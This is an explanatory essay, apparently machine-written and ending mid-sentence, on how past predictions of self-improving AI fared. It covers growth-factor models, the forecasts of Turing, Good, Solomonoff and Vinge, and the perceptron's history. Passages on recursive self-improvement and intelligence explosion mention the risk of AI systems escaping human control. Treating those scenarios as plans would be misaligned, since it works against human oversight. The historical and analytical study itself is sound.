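# How past predictions of self-bootstrapping knowledge systems fared

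## What it means to predict that a machine will start learning on its own

A self-bootstrapping knowledge system is a computer program that uses what it already knows to learn more, so that people no longer have to supply every new piece of knowledge. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have hoped for one since the field began. Hall (2007) recalls in *Self-improving AI* that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, listed self-improvement among seven problems to study. Some researchers even gave a date. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1989) answered "September 1, 1994". He called the answer tongue-in-cheek, but he did expect that by about then it would be cheaper for his program Cyc to grow by learning mostly on its own than by having people type knowledge into it.

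Lenat's date is a threshold claim, a prediction that a system will keep learning or improving largely without human help once it passes a stated point. An ordinary forecast, such as one that computers will translate novels by a certain year, is only about an ability, which may come from any amount of work by programmers. A threshold claim adds that programmers' work will no longer be what limits progress.

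The word "largely" is open to interpretation. Lenat still expected people to choose readings for the program, ask it questions and help it with hard passages. Whether such a program learns largely on its own depends heavily on what one counts as part of the system and whose effort one counts. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that human effort per improvement can fall while computation per improvement rises.

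### Gathering knowledge and improving the design

Threshold claims come in two kinds. In the first, a system gathers knowledge by itself, and what it has learned makes further learning easier. As Lenat put it, "The more you know, the more (and faster) you can learn." In the second, a system improves its own design, either by rewriting its code or by building a successor. For example, *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a possible future AI that designs and develops the next one with no human involvement.

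The two kinds of program can stall for different reasons. A program that gathers knowledge with a fixed learning method may stop when that method can find nothing new, however much the program has stored. A program that redesigns itself can in principle replace the method, but this keeps working only if each new version is better at redesigning. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes systems that get better from systems that get better at getting better. His example is a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more passes. The figures are illustrative, but the gains stop because the faster version does the same job sooner and has no new methods for speeding up code. Sunehag turns this idea into a test,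 which requires a successor to make comparable further improvements with less work.

In practice the two kinds overlap. Lenat wanted his knowledge base to hold methods of reasoning as well as facts, so adding knowledge could also change how the program learned.

The second kind is usually called recursive self-improvement, which means AI improving AI, with each improvement helping to make the next. In a note for METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, two researchers found three uses of the term. Some writers apply it to any feedback from the abilities of models to the improvement of models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth with no human in the loop. Under the broadest use there is nothing left to predict, since AI already helps to write the code of new AI. The two narrower uses set different thresholds,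 because progress could sustain itself while people still set its direction, and progress in a fully automatic laboratory could still slow down year after year. The two researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes and instead ask whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

### The growth factor

A threshold claim is mostly a claim about the growth factor, which is the average number of further gains that each gain brings about. The process grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The idea is as old as the field. Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles above and below critical size.

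Suppose a program begins with 100 gains, which might be new facts or improvements to its code, and each gain leads to an average of 0.8 more. The second round brings 80 gains, the third 64, and the fourth about 51. However long the program runs, the total never exceeds 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500, including the original 100. If each gain instead leads to an average of 1.1 more, the second round brings 110 gains and the third 121, and the rounds keep growing as long as that average holds.

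| Round | Gains at 0.8 | Running total at 0.8 | Gains at 1.1 | Running total at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 180 | 110 | 210 |
| 3 | 64 | 244 | 121 | 331 |
| 4 | 51 | 295 | 133 | 464 |
| 5 | 41 | 336 | 146 | 611 |
| 10 | 13 | 446 | 236 | 1,594 |
| 20 | 1 | 494 | 612 | 5,727 |

A program with a factor below 1 can still be useful. At 0.8 it multiplies whatever people put into it by five, and at 0.99 it would multiply it by a hundred. But it cannot keep learning without further input from people.

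An outside observer may find the two cases hard to tell apart, because often only the total is visible. After three rounds both programs in the table have more than doubled what they started with, and the observer can't tell from the first program's total of 244 that it has already found about half of what it will ever find. Continued human help makes the cases even harder to distinguish. If staff add another 100 gains in every round, each round's output equals the running total in the table. The program with a factor of 0.8 then produces 100 gains, then 180, then 244, and an observer would report that it is speeding up. Its output will level off at 500 a round and dwindle once the staff stop. With factors nearer to 1, the early rounds hardly differ. With the same help, a program at 0.95 produces 371 gains in the fourth round and a program at 1.05 produces 431, a gap that a rough measure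 of "gains" could easily hide.

Physicists faced this problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The factor there was the number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and how the neutron level rose and then settled after each one. Before the last step, Fermi announced that this time the level would keep rising. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Fermi could predict this because he had calculated beforehand how much uranium the reactor needed; he could not have predicted it from the earlier rises and plateaus alone. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as a simple starting case and says he is not arguing by analogy. He also notes that nobody understands thinking programs as well as Fermi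 understood uranium.

He sketches a range of outcomes for machines. A factor below 1 gives an "intelligence fizzle", and a factor just above 1 gives steady "combustion". At the far end of the range is an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement causes rapid, accelerating growth in machine ability.

The growth factor leaves out how long a round takes. At a factor of 1.1, the gains per round double in a little over seven rounds, or seven weeks if a round lasts a week and seven years if it lasts a year. Fermi's pile had a factor of only 1.0006 and relied on a small share of late neutrons to slow its growth. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same factor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 paper on the mathematics of such growth, calls the time per round "generation time" and treats it as a neglected parameter.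 According to its analysis, growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Nor does the factor have to stay put. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a close relative of it for AI research as

R = χa / σ

where a is how strongly a gain in AI ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R exceeds 1, small gains amplify from one development cycle to the next. In one of the paper's scenarios R starts at 0.75, rises slightly above 1 as more of the AI's work finds its way into its successors, and sinks below 1 again as the remaining problems harden. The ability gained in the meantime stays, but the self-amplification was temporary. Burtsev chose these values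 for illustration and did not measure them. The model nonetheless yields a useful warning for anyone reading a chart of AI progress: more money or more researchers can produce fast progress with R below 1, and a process that has just crossed 1 can look like ordinary acceleration. To tell which is which, one has to estimate feedback and difficulty over several cycles.

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 survey of routes to superhuman AI, says there is no historical precedent to which a model of recursive improvement could be fitted, and allows that capabilities might explode, taper off or do anything in between. However, people have made similar predictions before and built machines in the hope of fulfilling them.

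### The parts of a learning machine

A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules written in a form a program can reason with. People can read and correct it, but someone usually has to write each entry. The cost and slowness of this work are called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing what a program should try. Chess programs use heuristics to pick a few promising moves from the many legal ones. Good heuristics raise the number of discoveries per hour, but a program that relies on them may never try the options they leave out.

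A neural network instead stores what it learns in weights, the adjustable numbers that connect its many simple units. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. Large language models are neural networks that developers train, as Sunehag describes, to predict how a text continues. Nobody writes down a model's knowledge as separate entries, which removes much of the typing but makes it much harder to see what the model has learned.

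A verifier is whatever a learning system uses to check whether an answer is right, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a set of software tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, keeps the word for checks that come with a guarantee and calls the less certain ones judges. Verifier errors lower the growth factor. If each gain suggests 1.1 further gains, but only four in five of those the program accepts are real, the factor is 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and a process that seemed to be growing is dying out, even before counting the damage the false gains do to later learning. Chen and colleagues report that systems that train on their own output do well where answers are checkable, as in mathematics and programming, and get worse where they are not.

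### Four questions for any prediction

Comparing a claim from 1958 with one from 2026 requires asking the same four questions about each: what mechanism would drive the learning, what would mark the threshold, by what date the system would reach it, and what would follow. The answers for the two claims already mentioned show how much such predictions vary in what they specify.

| | Lenat, 1989 | Anthropic, 2026 |
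|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Knowledge makes it easier to learn whatever lies next to it | AI systems take over a growing share of the work of building AI |
| Threshold | Learning becomes cheaper than entering knowledge by hand | An AI designs and develops its own successor unaided |
| Date | September 1994 | "20XX?" |
| What follows | A program that people can teach through reading, and a revival of research on machine learning | Models that continuously improve themselves, with large benefits and a greater risk of losing control |

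A prediction like Lenat's can be right in some parts and wrong in others, and its date is the easiest part to check but often the least instructive. Lenat expected machines to learn from online texts. He was right about that ability but early, since today's language models acquire much of their knowledge that way, decades after 1994. He was wrong about the mechanism, at least for these systems. He considered the lack of a large hand-built knowledge base the major obstacle to automatic learning, but language models learned from text without one. This error is more serious than the early date because he had derived his threshold from the mechanism. If learning from text does not require such a base, the size of the base is little help in predicting when the learning will begin.

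A machine can also gain a predicted ability without the independence that was expected to come with it. Language models learn from text, but they do not yet keep their own learning going, because engineers still design them, select much of the text and decide when to train the next one.

The fourth question also needs separate treatment, because a system might reach the stated threshold and little might follow. Hall observes that if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine can presumably build another at the same level, but that neither fact implies unlimited improvement. This objection applies to Anthropic's threshold, because an AI that builds its own successor has crossed it even if the successor is barely better, and the next one barely better than that. Anthropic allows that its steep curves may turn out to be S-curves, which flatten, though it considers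 this unlikely. Its claim also has no date, so for now the evidence can bear only on the mechanism and on how close the threshold is.

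## Arguments for a threshold, from Turing to Vinge

The first people to predict that machines would sustain their own improvement had no such machine to observe, so they argued from biology, nuclear physics and the falling price of computers. Most stated their premises clearly enough for a reader to check what follows.

### Machines that build machines

In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself. Organisms have offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods evolution produces complex organisms from simpler ancestors, even though it seems plausible that a machine could build only machines simpler than itself.

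Von Neumann resolved the conflict with a design on paper. His machine sits in a reservoir of loose parts, of about a dozen kinds, and consists of a constructor, a copier and a controller. The constructor builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and the copier duplicates the instructions. The controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the copied instructions into the new machine. If the instructions describe the constructor, copier and controller, the machine builds a complete duplicate that can also reproduce. The instructions can also describe an extra device. A random change to that part of the instructions alters the device in later generations without affecting the ability to reproduce, so the machines could evolve.

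Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for this minimum. He regarded self-copying as trivial, since crystals copy themselves without becoming more complex.

The design shows that a machine's products need not be simpler than the machine, but not that they will be better. Von Neumann noted that the constructor can build something larger and more complex than itself only if it receives instructions for doing so. In nature, mutation supplies new instructions and natural selection removes the failures. A self-improving machine would need its own source of new designs and a verifier to sort them. Von Neumann did not say how high the minimum level of complexity is, so his threshold does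 not imply a date by which machines would cross it.

### Turing's pile and his child machine

Turing compared the mind to an atomic pile to answer the objection of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on computing, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He suggested that in most human minds an idea from outside leads on average to less than one further idea, but in a few it leads to a whole theory. He placed animals "very definitely" below the critical point and asked whether people could make a machine above it. He gave no reason to think they could, and described the passage as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

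Turing guessed that a computer would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play his imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a human. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce 1.1 billion digits, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

Since this was too slow, he proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. The argument has three premises:

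1. A child's brain starts with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".
2. Programmers can therefore write something like it fairly easily.
3. Teaching it takes about as much work as teaching a human child.

If all three hold, producing an adult mind this way takes a small fraction of the labour needed to program one directly. Hall puts the fraction at less than 1%, comparing part of one adult's time over 20 years with Turing's estimate of 3,000 years of labour.

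Turing presented the first premise as a hope and kept people in the process. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again, with human judgement taking the place of natural selection. Rewards and punishments alone would teach too slowly, because the amount of information they give a pupil cannot exceed their number, so the teacher would also need a language. But Turing allowed that the machine might improve how it learns by working out its own rules for reasoning, such as a rule to drop a method once another has proved quicker.

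In Hall's account, AI researchers spent most of the next half-century on the direct route, and by 2007 they were close to building a mind that had everything except the ability to learn and grow. Large language models later came closer to Turing's plan, with a comparatively short training program and a great many blank sheets. But they do not support his third premise, because they train on far more text than any child hears.

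### The last invention

The statistician I. J. Good took the step from a machine that learns to a machine that designs machines. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that once a machine was good enough, people could put it to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the best-known version of the argument, from a paper that Good published in 1965. It has four steps:

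1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and the first such machine would be the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

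Steps 1 and 2 imply that the machine is a better designer than any one person. To design something better than itself, it probably has to outdo whoever designed it, which may be thousands of people working for decades. Good's definition compares the machine only with individuals ("any man however clever").

Step 4 also depends on how much better each machine is than the one before. If the growth factor is below 1, every machine in the series can design a better one, as step 3 requires, and ability still levels off. Good's argument for an explosion therefore needs a further premise, which he did not state, that the gains do not shrink too quickly.

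Good did describe how people might reach the first machine, in a 1962 paper quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources. Our ancestors took billions of years to evolve and spent only about a million of them in human form, so Good thought the main difficulty might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one with that of the baby Newton only slightly more. People would educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He assumed that the time evolution took at each stage showed how hard that stage would be for engineers, which he had no way to check.

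The AI researcher Marvin Minsky was more specific about what a machine would need. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints part of an article in which he wrote that, to improve itself substantially, a program needs at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it finds one. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not meet these requirements. The programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, which put them below von Neumann's minimum. Once people had devised programs "with a genuine capacity for self-improvement", Minsky wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

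Whether the prediction can fail depends on what "genuine" means. If a program's capacity for self-improvement is genuine only when its improvements keep leading to more, the prediction is true by definition and does not help anyone recognise such a program in advance. If one successful rewrite is enough, the prediction can fail, as it does for Yampolskiy's example of a program that speeds up its own code a few times and then stops.

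### Solomonoff's equations

Good and Minsky did not work out how fast the process would go. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, did. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, supposed that people had built machines as able as human computer scientists and had set them to work on making computers cheaper. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

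d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, in units such that R = 1 would buy a second community of the original size in one year at the starting price. In the first equation, a given budget adds more researchers as computers get cheaper. In the second, the percentage rate at which computers improve is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, roughly the trend of his day. Once machines have doubled the community, the cost halves every two years. Together the equations give

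dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because of the squared term, c grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if it is 0.1 and 21.5 years if it is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long.

To get a calendar date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He estimated that matching the field would take ten thousand such machines, which would have cost $100 billion. At the usual rate of decline, the price would fall to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1, and the infinity would arrive in about 2036. Solomonoff thought hundredfold growth was very likely in those last 11 years, but he did not take the infinity literally, since infinities in science usually mean that the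 equations have stopped applying.

Solomonoff's equations start from the point at which a human-level machine exists. They are precise about what happens after that threshold but give almost no help in dating it. He expected such a machine perhaps ten years after a general theory of problem solving, and he allowed anywhere from 1 to 50 years for the theory. He also reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods.

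### Vinge's hardware curve

Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, based his forecast mainly on hardware. Computers had improved steadily for decades, and most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines expected them to match the raw power of the brain in 10 to 40 years. If people could create a machine equal to a human, Vinge saw "little doubt" that they could create a more intelligent one soon after. Such machines would then drive progress, and would create still more intelligent machines at ever shorter intervals.

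He supported the last step with an analogy. Natural selection tests a new behaviour by whether animals live or die. People can imagine the result instead, which is thousands of times faster for many problems, and machines that ran such simulations faster still would gain a similar lead over people. The analogy makes one large jump in speed believable, but it gives no reason to expect a series of jumps, since the human ability to imagine results arose once and did not lead people to redesign their own brains.

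Adequate hardware is also necessary but not sufficient. Vinge expected the software to involve "lots of false starts" and concluded that success would probably have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. He also described what failure would look like. If individual neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1993 might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work, leaving very powerful computers but no runaway.

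### The dates

Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been promising intelligent machines for thirty years, so he gave specific years. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good had given a date or a deadline at least four times.

| Forecast | Predicted event | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (1972 to 1989) | Missed |
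| Good, 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |

Good was less confident than the dates suggest. Muehlhauser's quotations show that the 1959 estimate applied only if the machine came within a hundred years, which Good considered "odds on". Good also gave the 1965 forecast only somewhat better than even odds, so its failure alone proves little.

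The step from 1978 to "by 2000" may not be a change of mind either. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces a note in which Good says he finished the first draft of the 1965 paper in April 1963, soon after he had named 1978. The two predictions are also compatible, since 1978 can be the likeliest year while the chance by 2000 is better than even. The later change is clearer, because between 1962 and 1970 his central date slipped by 16 years and the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. His argument for an explosion did not depend on these dates, because it concerns what happens after the first machine exists.

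The boldest predicted date from this period, and the least reliable, comes from a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The article, Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that. According to Darrach, other researchers thought 15 years was more realistic.

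Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI that describe Minsky's written rebuttal, and a 1990s interview in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". The article also contains plain errors. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that with the right equipment the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, though one historian noted that it could barely get along a straight corridor. The article opens with Darrach following the robot as it finds a ramp and pushes a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the project, said the team was changing computer systems throughout the visit and never gave a demonstration.

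The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky expected in 1970. The process it describes resembles the "rapid evolutionary process" of his 1966 article, so the date is more doubtful than the process. He was certainly an optimist, and wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

### Diminishing returns

Good, Minsky, Solomonoff and Vinge all assumed that each improvement would make the next one easier, or at least not much harder. Solomonoff came closest to stating this assumption. He identified the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing as the critical part of his equations, and admitted that beyond the technologies already in sight "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

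A small change to his second equation shows how much depends on that faith. Suppose that each further percentage gain takes more research as computers get better, in proportion to x raised to some power b:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac / xᵇ

Solomonoff's own version has b = 0. If b is 1, doubling the computing power per dollar also doubles the research needed for the next 1% gain. The following results use R = 0.1.

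| Value of b | Growth of the research community |
|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite after about 11 years |
| Between 0 and 1 | Infinite at some later date |
| 1 | 3.8 times its original size after 11 years, later doubling about every 5 years |
| Above 1 | Continues without limit, but at a percentage rate that eventually keeps falling |

In every row, machines do research that leads to better machines, so Good's third step holds, but only values of b below 1 produce anything like his explosion. The value of b is an empirical question that the arguments from Turing to Vinge don't settle. Researchers have since tried to estimate such returns from data.

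Hall gives several reasons to expect returns to fall, under the label "bootstrap fallacy", critics' name for the idea of a machine improving itself without limit. One is that for half a century, programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area their programmers had defined, and programs with a wider range "learned" only when someone programmed them. Another is that chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and human beings also settle into a stable understanding of the world when they grow up.

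The most general reason is inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some conclusions over others, which every learner needs. A strong bias makes learning fast, but it restricts what the system can learn and makes it likely to get stuck on a solution that no small change improves. A weak bias lets the system learn a wider range of things, but makes it too slow for all but small problems. Any learner fast enough to be useful should therefore do well where its bias happens to fit the world, and run out of easy gains elsewhere.

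Hall sets out this case to reject its conclusion. Individual scientists often cannot escape their biases, but a scientific community contains many people with different biases and can search until it finds a bias that fits. He sees no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. He adds that the same pessimistic reasoning would have predicted that evolution would stall at single-celled life.

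This is a good answer to the claim that learning must hit a ceiling, but a weaker one to the claim that returns diminish, because the number of scientists and their spending have also grown enormously. Science could have kept advancing while each scientist achieved less, so its history is compatible with values of b on either side of 1. Solomonoff expected better returns from a machine. He thought one with many times the capacity of one person would achieve far more than that multiple in research, because its parts could share all their information, while scientists have to rely mostly on speech. But he had no measurements to support this.

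Hall expected the takeoff to be slower than others had imagined, since it would need a community of machines as capable as research scientists. He estimated that ten years of progress in chips would let a human-level program produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, but he thought a single mind might become set in its ways however fast it ran. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, which would have delayed their contribution to AI research. Instead, programming was an early use of AI, and AI systems were helping to write their successors' code before any machine had matched people in all areas.

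## The perceptron and the neural-network forecasts of 1958

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, made his predictions about a machine that already existed as a simulation, while Turing, Good and Vinge had discussed machines that nobody had built. Rosenblatt's machine, which he called the perceptron, was an early neural network. The Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, presented it to reporters in Washington in July 1958.

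### What the Navy, the press and Rosenblatt said

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes the best-known report, in which the New York Times said the Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In a second Times article, Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. According to that article, recognising print, longhand and spoken commands was within reach, and translating speech was one difficult step further off.

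Rosenblatt's own account that summer, in his laboratory's magazine, was only slightly more cautious. Rosenblatt (1958) also expected reading, spoken commands and, one stage later, translation. He thought a perceptron might prepare abstracts of scientific literature and, in the more distant future, fly aircraft or explore space as a robot passenger. He did not mention walking, reproduction or consciousness. He warned against expecting practical applications soon, and left open whether the next stage would take "two years or ten years". The only firm date was for a pilot machine, which the Navy's Digital Computer Newsletter (1958) described as about a year from completion. Rosenblatt's team built it around the end of the decade.

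In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) blamed the wilder claims on journalists, comparing the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes to Rosenblatt the claim that people could build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious. The Navy also had a reason to seek publicity. Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding, told Olazaran that a government office needs press releases to keep public support.

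The most important prediction for the history of threshold claims is Rosenblatt's statement that the machine would learn to recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". His first design could not do this. Left alone, it ended up giving the same response to everything it saw. He then made each unit's strength decay in proportion to its current value, and reported a theorem that the new design would sort any environment into meaningful classes by itself. The threshold was therefore a small change in design, beyond which the machine would need no teacher. His completed simulations had tested only the first design.

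### What the demonstration showed

Reporters saw a simulation on an IBM 704, a $2 million computer belonging to the Weather Bureau. The program received 100 squares, each at a random position on the left or right of a field, and named the correct side 97 times. Rosenblatt said it had learned the difference after 30 to 40 squares.

This was an easy kind of learning. As Olazaran explains, the perceptron grouped images by how much they overlapped on its artificial retina, regardless of their shape. Squares on the left overlap with one another and not with squares on the right, so the machine could separate the two groups. If the demonstrators had added triangles of about the same size on both sides, it could not have told them from the squares. Nor could it detect any similarity between a square on the left and the same square on the right. The demonstration did not test whether the machine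 could recognise a shape wherever it appeared, which it would need to do to recognise people or even read a letter anywhere on a page.

### The learning rule

The pilot machine, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Fixed and largely random wires ran from the sensors to the association units, each of which responded to some combination of lit points. Only the connections from there to the response units could change. In 1960 Rosenblatt published a rule for changing them, which works as follows:

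1. Show the machine a pattern. Each association unit sends a signal v, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not.
2. The response unit multiplies each signal by the weight w of its connection and adds up the results. Its output o is 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise.
3. Compare o with the correct answer t. If they agree, change nothing.
4. If they disagree, change each weight by

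Δw = η(t − o)v

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the correction.

Suppose that three association units send the signals 1, 0 and 1 through weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and that the threshold is 0.5. The sum is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the output is 0. If the correct output is 1 and the learning rate η is 0.2, the first and third weights each rise by 0.2 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 0.2. The second weight stays the same because its unit sent 0. The weights are now 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, so the same pattern gives a sum of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and the output is 1.

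Correcting the weights for one pattern can make the answer to another wrong, so it is not obvious that the process ever ends. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights solves the task, and every pattern keeps being presented, the rule finds a solution after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights. The theorem does not establish whether a solution exists or how long the search will take. Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's leading critic, at first did not believe the result and later said he had "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it.

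The rule also needs someone to supply t. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher teaches a perceptron to tell men from women, using one switch marked "man / woman" and another marked "wrong / right". The machine classifies the long-haired Harrison as a woman, and the researcher marks it wrong. A person verified the answers, and by 1962 Rosenblatt himself listed excessive dependence on outside evaluation among the perceptron's problems.

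Learning one task also didn't make the next one easier to learn. The rule corrects each response unit separately, and the wiring beneath never changes, so a machine that had learned to recognize squares was no better prepared to recognize faces. In terms of the growth factor, each gain led to roughly no further gains. The perceptron could improve at a task that people set it, but nothing in its design would have made it move on to another task by itself.

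### A task it cannot learn

Some tasks have no solution for the rule to find. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the inputs feed a response unit directly, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. The four cases require:

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on | 0 | 0 < θ |
| First on | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| Second on | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
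| Both on | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

The second and third conditions make w₁ + w₂ at least 2θ. Since θ is positive, the sum exceeds θ, which contradicts the fourth condition, so training cannot find weights that satisfy all four.

An extra unit between input and output solves the problem. This unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the response unit has a weight of −2. The inputs connect to the response unit with weights of 1, and the response unit has a threshold of 0.5. It switches on when one input is on, because it receives 1, but stays off when both are on, because it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

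In the Mark I, an association unit that happened to have the right wiring could play this part, so the machine could compute exclusive-or on two points. Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether the number of lit points is odd. Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every point on the retina. An association unit in the Mark I could have at most 40 connections, so the machine could not compute parity over its whole retina of 400 points.

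The general remedy is to let the machine learn its intermediate units instead of fixing them in advance. Researchers knew this by 1961, when a review of the field used exclusive-or to illustrate the problem and noted that nobody had a general method for training the intermediate layers. The perceptron rule can't train them because it compares a unit's output with the right answer, which is known only for the output units.

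### Why the research stopped

Two of the three main American groups working on neural networks had given up by about 1966, according to Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved. This does not fit the usual story that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* ended neural-network research. Popular Science's 1989 article tells that story, describing the field as active until 1969.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had its own learning rule and a machine with 1,000 weights. The group tried for years to train a second layer but failed, and Widrow recalled this as the main reason he stopped. His rule was used successfully in modems and in antennas that suppress interference. The group at the Stanford Research Institute built Minos, the largest neural network of the period, and ran into the same problem. As money ran out, its members hired one of Minsky's students to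 teach them the programming language LISP and switched to working on the robot Shakey.

Until he died in a sailing accident in 1971, Rosenblatt kept working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak. It was supposed to notice a mouse and announce it. But he could not raise the money for large machines. The Navy's research office made only small grants, and the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), which could spend millions, had chosen symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols.

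The book still mattered. Minsky had made many of its arguments in public since the late 1950s, and Olazaran thinks they contributed to the crisis well before 1969, with the book as the final "push". Its theorems concerned machines with a single trainable layer. For machines with several, it offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement", yet many readers thought it had ruled out the whole approach. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people also cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair point about parity, but it does not address the perceptron's trouble with recognising a shape in a new position, which people do easily.

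The engineers needed a way to train more than one layer, and they could not find it. Olazaran's interviews support this explanation alongside rivalry and funding, even though he is a sociologist who holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy and might be expected to emphasize the social causes.

### Backpropagation and the forecasts of the 1980s

Rosenblatt had come close in his 1962 book, which describes a "back-propagating error correction procedure" that passes errors from the response units back towards the sensors. But he had no mathematical theory of how it would perform. One obstacle was the threshold, which makes a unit's output jump from 0 to 1. A small change in a weight usually leaves that output unchanged, so there is no way to tell from it which way to adjust the weight.

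In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams replaced the jump with a smooth curve. It then becomes possible to calculate how much each weight contributes to the final error. For an intermediate unit j with output oⱼ, the error signal is

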